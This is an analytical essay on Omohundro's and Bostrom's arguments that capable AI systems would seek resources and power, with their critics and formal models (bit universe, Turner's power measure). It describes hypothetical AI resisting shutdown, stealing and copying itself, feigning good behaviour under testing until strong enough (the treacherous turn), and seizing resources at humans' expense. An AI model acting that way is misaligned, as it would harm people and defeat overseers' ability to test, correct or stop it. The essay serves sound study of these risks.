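# Omohundro and Bostrom on why AI systems would acquire resources, and what their arguments leave undefined

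## Omohundro's argument for a resource drive, 2007 to 2012

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that almost any sufficiently capable AI system would try to acquire resources such as energy, raw materials and computing power, whatever task its designers gave it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early argument for this in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it more generally in 2012 and 2014. If this is true, an AI system given a harmless task could still cause harm.

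Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only task is to play chess, which seems about as harmless as a goal can be. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) predicted that such a robot would break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources unless its designers took great care. No programmer would have told it to steal, which raises the question of why it would.

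The answer turns on the difference between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Winning at chess is the robot's final goal, and owning a faster processor is at most an instrumental one. Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Since actions rarely have certain results, they compare actions by expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

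$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over its possible outcomes, and $U$ is the utility function. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. If it keeps its current processor, it will win 100. If it first tries to get a faster one, it has an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of winning none, an average of 160. Trying for the faster processor therefore has the higher expected utility, even though processors are not in the utility function.

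### From chess to theft

Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, which named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He argued that the resource drive promotes rapid physical expansion and "imperialism". Later that year, he set out the case more directly in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper that later authors usually cite. It defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

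Omohundro's argument starts with self-improvement. In the talk, he calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. A sufficiently powerful system can change its own software and hardware, and such changes are unusually valuable because they raise its performance from then on. A chess robot that finds a faster way to search through possible moves will play every later game better. A botched change that replaced chess with checkers in its utility function would spoil every later game, so the robot has reason to model itself carefully and make its goal explicit before it changes anything. Omohundro doubts that engineers could simply forbid self-improvement, because a system with an aversion to editing its own code might build a second machine to run the improved version.

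Self-improvement then pushes the system towards consistency. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, this person drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, using up time and fuel. Anyone who notices these circular preferences can charge for each leg of the trip. Omohundro generalizes from this example using the expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. A chess robot with circular preferences among three processors would pay a little for every swap and end up with its original processor and less money for chess.

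Firms and animals also suffer for such mistakes, but only when a rival exploits them. A self-improving machine could search itself for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Omohundro expects it to fix them if the repairs don't take too many resources, and so to become more like the rational agent of economic theory.

Omohundro lists four basic resources: matter, space, time and free energy, which is the part of a system's energy that can drive a machine or other process. Pursuing almost any goal takes some of each. The chess robot needs matter for its processors, energy to run them, space to hold them and time to think. With more of these resources, it can look further ahead or play more games. Having more than it needs does no harm, because it can leave the surplus unused.

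*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this last point exactly. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies (plans of action) open to an agent without some resource, and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it with the resource. If every old policy remains available, at its old value and at no extra cost, then

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi)$$

where $V$ is the expected value of a policy and the supremum, "sup", is roughly the best value the agent can reach. This is weaker than it may look. The two sides may be equal, in which case the resource adds nothing. And the result covers only options that come free, whereas real acquisition takes time, alters the environment and may provoke other people. Philosophers have since made much of this gap between a resource being useful and its being worth seeking.

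The robot could buy its electricity without harming anyone, but its utility function counts only games of chess, so a bank's losses or a bystander's injuries have zero weight. If robbing the bank would yield more chess than earning the money, robbery has the higher expected utility. Omohundro compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, though the argument holds even if the robot is indifferent to people rather than malicious. The robot would also have reason to stop anyone who tried to unplug it, since an unplugged robot wins no games and nothing in its utility function counts against stopping them.

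### The wider restatement

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, a post based partly on a forthcoming paper, repeated the argument with a longer list of useful resources. The robot now benefits from money, which buys chess books and pays for tutors, and from computing power and information. It also benefits from acquiring resources early, because they serve it for longer and the first to reach them can keep others away. Omohundro therefore expects it to explore, eventually in space, where most resources are. If someone else already holds the resources, he lists ways to get them that range from trade to manipulation, theft, domination and murder.

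Trade seems out of place among these methods. A robot that gives chess lessons to pay its electricity bill has acquired resources without acting like a sociopath. So even if we grant the drive to acquire, the alarming conclusion needs a further premise, that force or fraud takes fewer of the robot's resources than honest exchange. The 2008 talk included stealing but not trade, which made this premise easy to miss.

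Omohundro did not think that engineers could block the dishonest means one at a time. In *The Future of Computing: Meaning and Values*, an article published in January 2012 on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he imagines them trying to stop the robot from robbing people at cash machines. If they give it a revulsion to standing within ten feet of a cash machine, it robs people from ten feet away. If they give it the value that stealing money is wrong, it steals something else or finds a way of getting money that does not count as stealing. Money is still useful for chess, so the robot looks for a way around each rule. For early systems he proposed a broader remedy, a utility function that puts a low value on using anything outside a fixed initial pool of resources. If a designer managed this, it would counteract the drive, a possibility his definition always allowed for.

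### What the argument leaves open

It is not clear whether a "drive" is a prediction about what AI systems will do or a claim about what they have reason to do. The definition in Omohundro's 2007 paper reads as a prediction. But in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes about what a chess player "should" do, arguing that it should try to stay on if being turned off means playing no chess. As a claim about reasons, this is hard to fault. The 2012 article makes a weaker claim than the 2007 definition, that a system need not obey its drives but will lose something if it does not. To predict behaviour from reasons, we also have to assume that the system notices the reason, can act on it and has no stronger reason against. Bostrom later complained that the word "drive" is unhelpful. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* points out that filling out a tax form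 every year is a drive in Omohundro's sense, though not in the psychologist's.

The list of resources is unsettled too. Space, time, matter and free energy are physical, and an agent that uses a joule or an atom for one purpose cannot use it for another at the same time. Money is worth something only while other people accept it. Information can be shared without being given up, since a robot that copies a grandmaster's notes leaves the grandmaster with the notes. Conflict follows fairly directly when two agents want the same matter, but a separate argument is needed to show that they would fight over information. If a resource is anything that helps with a goal, the claim that agents benefit from resources becomes true by definition and predicts very little.

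The phrase "almost all" is also undefined. It might mean most of the utility functions one could write down, most of the goals engineers would choose, or most of the goals training would produce, and a claim about one of these sets does not carry over to the others. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists some exceptions, such as an AI with the goal of using as few resources as possible, or one that should destroy itself so that a more capable AI with the same goal can take over. Omohundro regarded such goals as perverse and irrelevant to practical technology, which is plausible for systems that people build on purpose. The chess example also depends on how the goal is specified. In the 2013 version, the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible, so there is always another game to win. A robot that had to win only one match would have much less use for extra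 computing power.

This leaves open how many resources are enough. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book that adopts Omohundro's argument, gives the extreme answer: an agent that only wants to win chess games may dismantle the world for material to enlarge its "chess brain". Omohundro's 2012 work on agents with limited computing power suggests a more modest answer. In it, expected utility never falls as computing power grows, but the gains usually shrink, and they stop once the agent can work out the best action exactly. If acquiring computing power lowers expected utility at all, an agent should stop before that point, when getting another processor would lose more utility than the processor would add. A robot playing a single match might stop early, while one that can always start another game on another machine might not stop until the matter runs out. Omohundro's argument does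 not establish which case is typical.

### Waser's and Bales's objections

Later in 2008, at a symposium in Virginia, the AI researcher Mark Waser answered that a really intelligent system would behave well. Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, called ethics an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning that such systems tend towards it from many different starting points. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, recalls the reasoning that selfishness works for humans only briefly, until others retaliate, and that any agent with adequate foresight will take this into account. By this reasoning, if the chess robot robbed a bank, the police would shut it down, and it would win fewer games than if it had behaved honestly. Waser thus accepts Omohundro's style of reasoning but disagrees about which actions would best serve the system's goals.

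The obvious reply is that whether an agent gains by behaving well depends on how strong it is relative to others. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, argued that greater intelligence does not by itself bring better conduct. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises the part of Fox's argument that is relevant to Waser. On Fox's account, agents that behave well for instrumental reasons do so because others can monitor, punish and reward them, and we may be unable to do any of these things to a superintelligent system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reached a similar result in a mathematical model, where agents trade only as long as they gain more by trading than by taking resources by force.

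Between the helpless robot and the invincible one lies a large middle ground, which Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined. An AI that might lose a fight has less to gain from starting one. Write $C$ for its utility if it cooperates, $W$ if it attacks and wins, and $L$ if it attacks and loses. Attacking has the higher expected utility only if the probability of winning, $p$, satisfies

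$$p>\frac{C-L}{W-L}$$

Suppose the chess robot wins 1,000 games by cooperating, 1,500 after a successful theft and none if it is caught. Theft then gives it more expected wins only if the chance of success is above two in three. If a successful theft led to 100,000 wins, a chance just over 1% would be enough. Waser's objection is therefore strongest for goals that a modest amount of resources can satisfy, and Shulman accordingly suggested building systems whose demands people could meet with few resources. Waser still maintained in 2014 that sociability would prevail eventually, but he conceded that a badly designed system could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, which is most of what Omohundro needs to support his practical warning.

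The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, disputes an earlier step, from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility. The theorem behind that step requires preferences to meet several conditions. Circular preferences violate one of them, transitivity, and lead to a sure loss. But no one has produced an argument that violating another condition, continuity, also leads to a sure loss. Continuity requires that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for some gain. A chess robot that refused any chance of its own destruction would violate it. The robot might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, which would be odd, but it would get something it values in return.

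Bales also doubts that advanced systems would bother to remove every exploitable preference. A weakness does harm only if somebody knows of it and is willing and able to exploit it. Removing it takes computation and effort that the system could use elsewhere, and a swindler could still use lies or threats, which work even on perfectly consistent agents. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those in the Memphis example, yet they survive in highly competitive markets.

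Last, he argues that "maximizes expected utility" rules out no behaviour, because an observer who is free to choose the utility function can describe any conduct as maximizing it. The driver between Memphis, New York and Chicago, for example, might value being in a different city each day, in which case the trip is worth the money.

The first two points do only limited damage to the resource argument. Bales allows that development will probably push AI systems towards fewer exploitable mistakes, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. The resource step also doesn't need a perfect maximizer, only a system that pursues its goal with reasonable competence and has a goal that resources serve. A chess robot with a phobia of tiny risks, or with no settled preference between two openings, still wins more games on a faster processor. The last point is more serious because it bears on the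 words "almost all". If any utility function is allowed, some reward sitting still, and the theorem gives no reason to think those are rare. Bales suggests finding out what goals AI systems are likely to have, perhaps by studying current training methods, on the assumption that later systems will descend from them.

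## Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, 2012 to 2014

Nobody knows what goals advanced AI systems will have. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012), then at Oxford, considered several ways to predict what a superintelligent agent, one that reasons far better than any human, would do. If its designers could reliably give it a goal, we could expect it to pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. Even without knowing its goal, we could work out what would be useful for almost any goal and expect the agent to want that.

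Bostrom needed the last method because he thought the goals could be very strange. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what agents with different final goals would have in common. Bostrom claims that we can identify several "instrumental values", things worth having as means, that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares them to eyesight, which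 is useful in so many environments that it has evolved repeatedly.

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Omohundro but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He gives the example of tax forms, which people file to avoid trouble, though hardly anyone has an urge to file them. A superintelligent agent might likewise gather resources for a practical reason, without any urge to do so. If so, it should stop when that reason no longer applies, just as a person who moves to a country without income tax stops filing.

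Bostrom lists five convergent values: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He allows for exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. An agent might also need less cognitive ability over time, like the sea squirt, whose larva attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also doubts, as Bales later did, that agents would remove every inconsistency, since an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

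### Why a modest goal might take a galaxy

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to expect that a superintelligence with no social life would settle for enough computing power to run its own mind. One might expect this because people gather far more than they need to live, but often do so for status, mates or influence.

Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could turn space, time, matter and free energy to almost any purpose. It could use them to run faster or for longer, make backups, build defences, or create new lives and simulated civilizations. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet's resources.

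Acquiring resources would also become easy. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, self-repairing spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. Once an agent had launched one successful probe, the probe's descendants could settle a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Because this would take the agent so little effort, even resources of marginal value would be worth having. An agent that cared only about its home planet, for example, could still use distant matter to build computers to work out better uses for the planet and defences to protect it. Bostrom thinks this process might well continue indefinitely, even if the benefits shrank steeply, because acquiring more resources would keep getting easier.

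An agent that cares less about the future than the present might seem likely to stop at some point. Bostrom deals with this in a footnote. Say that a probe launched $t$ years from now has benefits worth $b$ and costs worth $c$, both valued at the time of launch, and that the agent discounts each year by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The probe's value today is then

$$\delta^{t}(b-c)$$

As $t$ grows, this shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. If $b$ and $c$ stay the same, a probe worth launching now will still be worth launching in 100 million years. The footnote does not show that the first probe is worth launching. Its benefits arrive long after its costs, so an impatient agent would assign $b$ a very low value. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons an agent might not develop a technology.

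"Unlimited" acquisition here means that the agent sets no limit of its own. There is still a physical limit, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry the remaining matter out of reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, reports his estimate that the reachable part of the universe would allow at least 10<sup>85</sup> computational operations.

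### Thirty-two paperclips

The hardest case for Bostrom is an agent whose goal looks easy to finish. His example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them and check that each meets the specifications, then check again in case the first check was faulty, and so on. Each check makes success slightly more certain. As long as no other action has higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

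To see how this works, let the agent's utility be 1 if it has made 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and suppose that at first there is a 1% chance that something is wrong. If each check finds and repairs 90% of whatever faults remain, the $n$th check raises expected utility by

$$\Delta_n = 0.009\times 0.1^{\,n-1}$$

The first check adds 0.009 and the fourth only 0.000009. The gain never reaches zero, so if checks have no drawback, another is always worth making. But if each check also subtracts even 0.00001 from the agent's utility, the agent stops after three.

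Bostrom himself says the agent could go on without limit if there were "no relevant cost to the agent". The 32-paperclip agent's utility function counts only paperclips, so the electricity it uses and the people it displaces are not relevant costs, but a danger to the paperclips is. After three checks, the chance of a fault is one in 100,000. If seizing a power station to run more checks carried a one in 10,000 risk that people would destroy the paperclips in response, the agent would do better to leave the power station alone. By Shulman's reasoning about when an AI should attack, the agent would expand only if its chance of success were above 99.999%. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might accept far worse odds, because it would have far more to gain.

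Designers could also deliberately discourage a system from acquiring resources. Omohundro suggested putting a low value on using resources outside a fixed pool. But stating a goal that stays limited is harder than it sounds. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, lists as one of its suggested research problems how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking for the whole universe to be used to slightly improve the odds of getting them.

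### Singletons, rivals and weavers

Bostrom writes that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would lead a singleton to acquire resources without limit. A singleton is a superintelligent agent that has no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore determine global policy alone. He does not claim that every capable agent can expand safely. Agents without easy ways to acquire and convert resources may often find that getting more isn't worth the resources and effort it takes. The same may be true of agents with equally capable rivals, who might already have taken everything within reach. An agent that isn't sure whether it has rivals faces strategic problems that, Bostrom says, we do not fully understand and that may seriously qualify his examples.

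The warning people usually draw from the thesis therefore depends on whether the AI system is a singleton. If it became one, it could take everything and nobody could stop it. Until then, humans could oppose it, and the argument for unlimited acquisition doesn't yet apply. Bostrom is less careful about this in the paper's conclusion than in its main text. He writes in the conclusion that an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason, "in many situations", to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats to itself. He doesn't mention singletons there, and for weaker agents the main text mostly gives reasons to doubt this claim.

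When he discusses technology, Bostrom adds a further condition. Better technology is a convergent goal only if we consider it within a particular social setting and judge its costs and benefits by a particular agent's final values. For example, mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddites, handloom weavers who expected the looms to make their skills obsolete, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Bostrom doesn't repeat this condition for resources, although he says their value depends on the available technology.

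The value of acquiring resources seems to depend on an agent's situation and its final values. A small country that discovers oil may attract an invader, and a chess robot with a warehouse full of processors may attract thieves. Someone who wants a forest left standing cannot use its timber without defeating the goal, but could fence it with timber from elsewhere. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that cares only about its home planet. But matter is a general-purpose resource only for an agent that doesn't mind how the matter ends up arranged, so an agent that wanted the whole universe left as it is would have almost nothing to acquire.

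The social part of the condition mostly doesn't apply to a singleton, since nobody else is there to invade or steal. It may still apply in part. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it, and self-copying probes look like a good example. If the goals of distant copies drifted over millions of years, the singleton would have created its own rivals. Counting only the resources needed to build one probe leaves out this risk.

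### The wording of the thesis

Just before his formal statement, Bostrom puts the thesis more strongly. He describes objectives that are useful for "almost any final goal" and that "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue. In the formal statement, these phrases become "a wide range" and "many", neither of which has to mean most. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to switch on a particular system. If almost any agent would seek resources, they need a reason to think that this one is an exception. They can't estimate how likely it is to seek resources if they know only that many agents would, because many others might not.

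The word "situations" has the same problem. Resources might help an agent in many conceivable situations but not in the one it is likely to face. Some goals also don't have "chances" of being realized in the way the thesis requires. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips can succeed or fail, but one that wants to make as many as possible never finishes. We could say instead that resources promote its goal, but then we need to explain what promoting a goal is. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires such an account.

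Bostrom explains part of what he means by "likely". Other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize that something would be useful to it. But, as with Omohundro's drives, an agent may recognize a reason to do something and still have a stronger reason not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it, and adds that even the second claim leaves open how far the agent would go.

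Bostrom's thesis does not specify how many resources an AI would pursue, so a robot that buys a single battery counts as pursuing resources. He concludes that an AI would seek unlimited resources through his argument about interstellar probes, which adds assumptions about technology and rivals that are not in the thesis. Someone who thinks that such probes will always be expensive can accept the thesis and reject that conclusion. Häggström, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, found the criticisms of the theory "far from conclusive" but thought that its scope still needed clarifying.

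Bostrom restated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), with the same five values. The version that IEET quotes has "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" in place of "many intelligent agents". "Situated" presumably means placed in some environment, and "broad spectrum" suggests variety more than number. Neither change specifies what share of agents he has in mind.

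### From resources to extinction

The book does add an argument that an AI system might become a singleton. The legal scholar John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), sets out the reasoning of its eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", step by step. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a singleton. The orthogonality thesis implies that its final goals might have nothing to do with human welfare, and the instrumental convergence thesis implies that it would probably have reason to keep acquiring resources. Human bodies contain useful atoms, and people depend on many other resources to survive. The outcome, Bostrom writes, "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

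Bostrom hedges each step of his argument. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours and "would likely" have reasons for open-ended acquisition. If we read these as chances of 50%, 50% and 80%, each assuming the steps before it, the combined chance is 20%. That is alarming, but an outcome with a 20% chance would not normally be called the default. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states the conclusion more cautiously, calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". "Default" may instead mean what happens if nobody prevents it, like Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted". Much of the rest of Bostrom's book is about how designers might prevent it.

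Developers could test a system in a closed environment before releasing it. Bostrom replies that good behaviour under test is a convergent instrumental goal, whatever the system's final goals. An unfriendly system would behave well until it was strong enough that human opposition no longer mattered, and then stop. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, objects that this argument could mean that no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence of safety. He compares it to the reply some theists give to the problem of evil, that apparently pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding.

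The reply also implies that good behaviour is a convergent instrumental value for a weak system under test, although it is not among Bostrom's five. Good behaviour may well include leaving other people's resources alone. The same system, with the same final goal, could then have reason to hold back until it gains the upper hand and then take everything.

### Power in the paper and the book

Bostrom's list of five instrumental values does not include power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power "plays little explicit role" in the 2012 paper, though much of the list could count as power if power means the ability to achieve one's own goals. Bostrom warns in the paper's last sentence that superintelligent agents might gain extreme power and influence, but he does not define power there.

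The book comes closest to defining power with the term "decisive strategic advantage". A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is power in the sense of control over other people, so it depends on what those people have. Bostrom also defines the "cognitive superpowers" in his sixth chapter relative to others. According to *Superintelligence 8*, abilities such as hacking, strategizing and social manipulation count as superpowers only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An agent that doubles its processors while its rivals triple theirs has more resources but may have less power in this sense.

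The side with more resources may also fail to keep control. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it more likely that others would take an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. Another participant pointed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions, though others answered that disease and local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. Intelligence may not bring control either. In a review of Bostrom's book that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested that a supercomputer might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no corresponding gain in power.

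In 2012 Bostrom did connect control to one item on his list, cognitive enhancement. He argued that an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly, because it might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future as it preferred. Control over others is plainly useful to that agent. Bostrom did not claim that control would be useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and the agent with 32 paperclips and a nervous human neighbour might be better off not seeking it.

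## Formal models choose definitions of resources and power, 2015 to 2021

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in ordinary language, so they could leave the word "resources" vague. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent will seek resources has to define them first, and much of the result depends on the definition. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made one of the earliest attempts at such a proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, announced their model in November 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the model's purpose as making Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments more precise and testing them in simple settings.

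### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a universe into regions, each in some state at each moment. An agent holds a pool of resources. At each step it decides which resources to commit to each region and what to do there. The resources it commits to a region determine which actions it can take. Those actions change the region's state, and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' states when it halts.

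A resource in this model is anything that makes actions available, including energy, matter, machines, techniques and whatever the agent needs to travel to distant regions. Money and information are therefore resources if they make actions available. But the definition also builds in part of the conclusion, because surplus resources are always safe in reserve. The model has no equivalent of the warehouse of processors that attracts thieves.

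Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider what an agent will do in a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where people live. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it borrows and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. An indifferent agent loses nothing by carrying out such a plan if it doesn't tie up resources needed elsewhere, so at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region, though another may leave the region alone.

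To show that the agent must take something, they add the condition that the resources be useful. Let $u$ be the best result the agent can get in the other regions without drawing on this one, $u^{+}$ a better result that the cheap lunch would pay for, and $\Delta$ the most that the state of this region can matter to the agent. If

$$u^{+}>u+\Delta$$

then every best plan takes resources from the region. For an indifferent agent $\Delta$ is zero, so any gain elsewhere is enough.

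In the theorem, an agent "takes resources" from a region if it performs even one action there that yields something new. An agent that put a single solar panel on a roof and left the rest of the town alone would satisfy the theorem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares need a more specific example, called the bit universe, to get an agent that takes everything in a region.

### The bit universe

Each region of the bit universe is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

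Suppose people live in a region called Home, whose five bits read 1 0 1 1 0, and the agent gives Home a weight of 0. It gives a weight of 1 to another region, Away, whose five bits are all 0. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves Home alone, it has to burn some of Away's bits for the energy to flip others, and it ends up with two 1s there. If it burns all five of Home's bits, it can set all five of Away's to 1. So $u$ is 2, $u^{+}$ is 5, and Home ends as X X X X X. The agent would still burn Home if it gave Home a weight of 0.1, because Home's state could then change its utility by at most 0.5, and the gain in Away is 3.

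The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that nothing in the model makes the weight low. He points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could be expected to give the human region a large one. If Home's weight were 2, the agent would burn bits in Away and use the energy on Home.

That is a fair criticism of the example, but a large weight may not give the people in Home what they want. With a weight of 2, the agent uses Away's energy to turn Home's two 0s into 1s, and the residents may have liked the 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the agent won't leave the human region alone, whatever its weights are, and that human preferences are too complicated to be satisfied by accident. (A region that was already all 1s would be an exception if its weight were large enough.) Thorstad answers that this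 claim about human preferences goes beyond the theorems, and that existing AI systems reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements.

The two sides mostly disagree about how hard it is to give an agent a suitable utility function, and the theorems can't settle that because they take the utility function as given. Thorstad suggests some simple safeguards. For example, the agent could estimate how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic and ignore any act that scores too low. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also list better goals and agents that don't maximize anything as possible solutions, but they expect difficulties with both. For example, an agent that only has to find a good enough plan might build a powerful maximizer to do the work.

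They also use the model to argue against the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They answer that an agent with plenty of energy elsewhere can still take ours. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter.

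This answer works only while the agent has a use for more energy. Suppose the bit universe also contains a desert of five 0s, which the agent ignores as it ignores Home. The agent can now burn the desert, set all of Away's bits and leave Home as it was, and no other plan does better. Tipler could therefore be right about an agent that can get everything it wants from unclaimed energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this case by assuming that the agent values every region except the human one, and that those regions contain enough 0s.

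Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several limits of their model. Its agent is nearly omniscient, while a real system might never find the plan that strips a region of its resources. The agent also stands outside its universe, so the model cannot easily represent an agent acquiring computing power for its own mind. The model treats other agents only as features of a region and assumes that the agent can predict their reactions.

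### Carlsmith and the change of subject to power

By 2021, much of the discussion was about power rather than resources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argued that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". The report treats all five of Bostrom's instrumental values as things that promote an agent's power to achieve its objectives, which makes resource acquisition one form of power-seeking among several.

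If power means the ability to achieve one's own goals, the remark is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what would give a particular agent that ability. Carlsmith therefore calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, and argues that money, computing power, infrastructure and social influence are useful for a very wide variety of objectives.

One of his examples is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps, but locked them away because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. Something can thus be worth controlling only because a rival would benefit from it, which is easy to miss if we define a resource by what it lets its owner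 do.

Carlsmith also describes a possible exception. Suppose an AI system in charge of an electrical grid wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. It might plan skilfully towards this bad objective and still never consider plans that involve seeking power, perhaps because its training discouraged them.

Carlsmith is concerned with power over humans, and the phrase "almost by definition" does not apply to that kind of power. A chess robot that learns a new opening is better able to achieve its goal, but it has gained no control over anybody. Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. For a formal version of a similar argument, he refers to work by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and others.

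### Turner's definition of power

That work is Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function, which represents its goal, gives each state a number. The agent's power in a state $s$ is

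$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the current state. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. $V^{*}(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent can collect starting from $s$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many possible reward functions, used to measure how well the agent could do at a range of goals. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

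Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. From one state, the agent can only move to a single end state, where it stays for ever and collects the same reward $r$ at every step. Then

$$V^{*}-R(s)=r(\gamma+\gamma^{2}+\dots)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r$$

The fractions cancel and leave $r$, which averages 1/2, so the power of this state is 1/2. From another state the agent can reach any of three permanent end states, and it picks the one with the highest reward. The highest of $n$ such random numbers averages $n/(n+1)$, so with three end states the power is 3/4.

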